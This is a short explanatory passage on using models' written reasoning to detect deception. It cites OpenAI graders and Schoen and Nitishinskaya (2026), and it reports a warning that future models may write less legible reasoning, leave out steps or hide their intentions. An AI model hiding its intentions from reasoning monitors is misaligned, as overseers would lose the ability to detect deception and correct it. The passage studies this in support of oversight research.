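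Developers already use a partial account of how a model produces its behaviour when they read its written reasoning. OpenAI's graders relied on this reasoning to detect deception, because a false statement looks much the same whether the model is lying or mistaken. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, think that current models still offer a chance to study such reasoning directly, but Williams and colleagues warn that future models may write less legible reasoning, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions.
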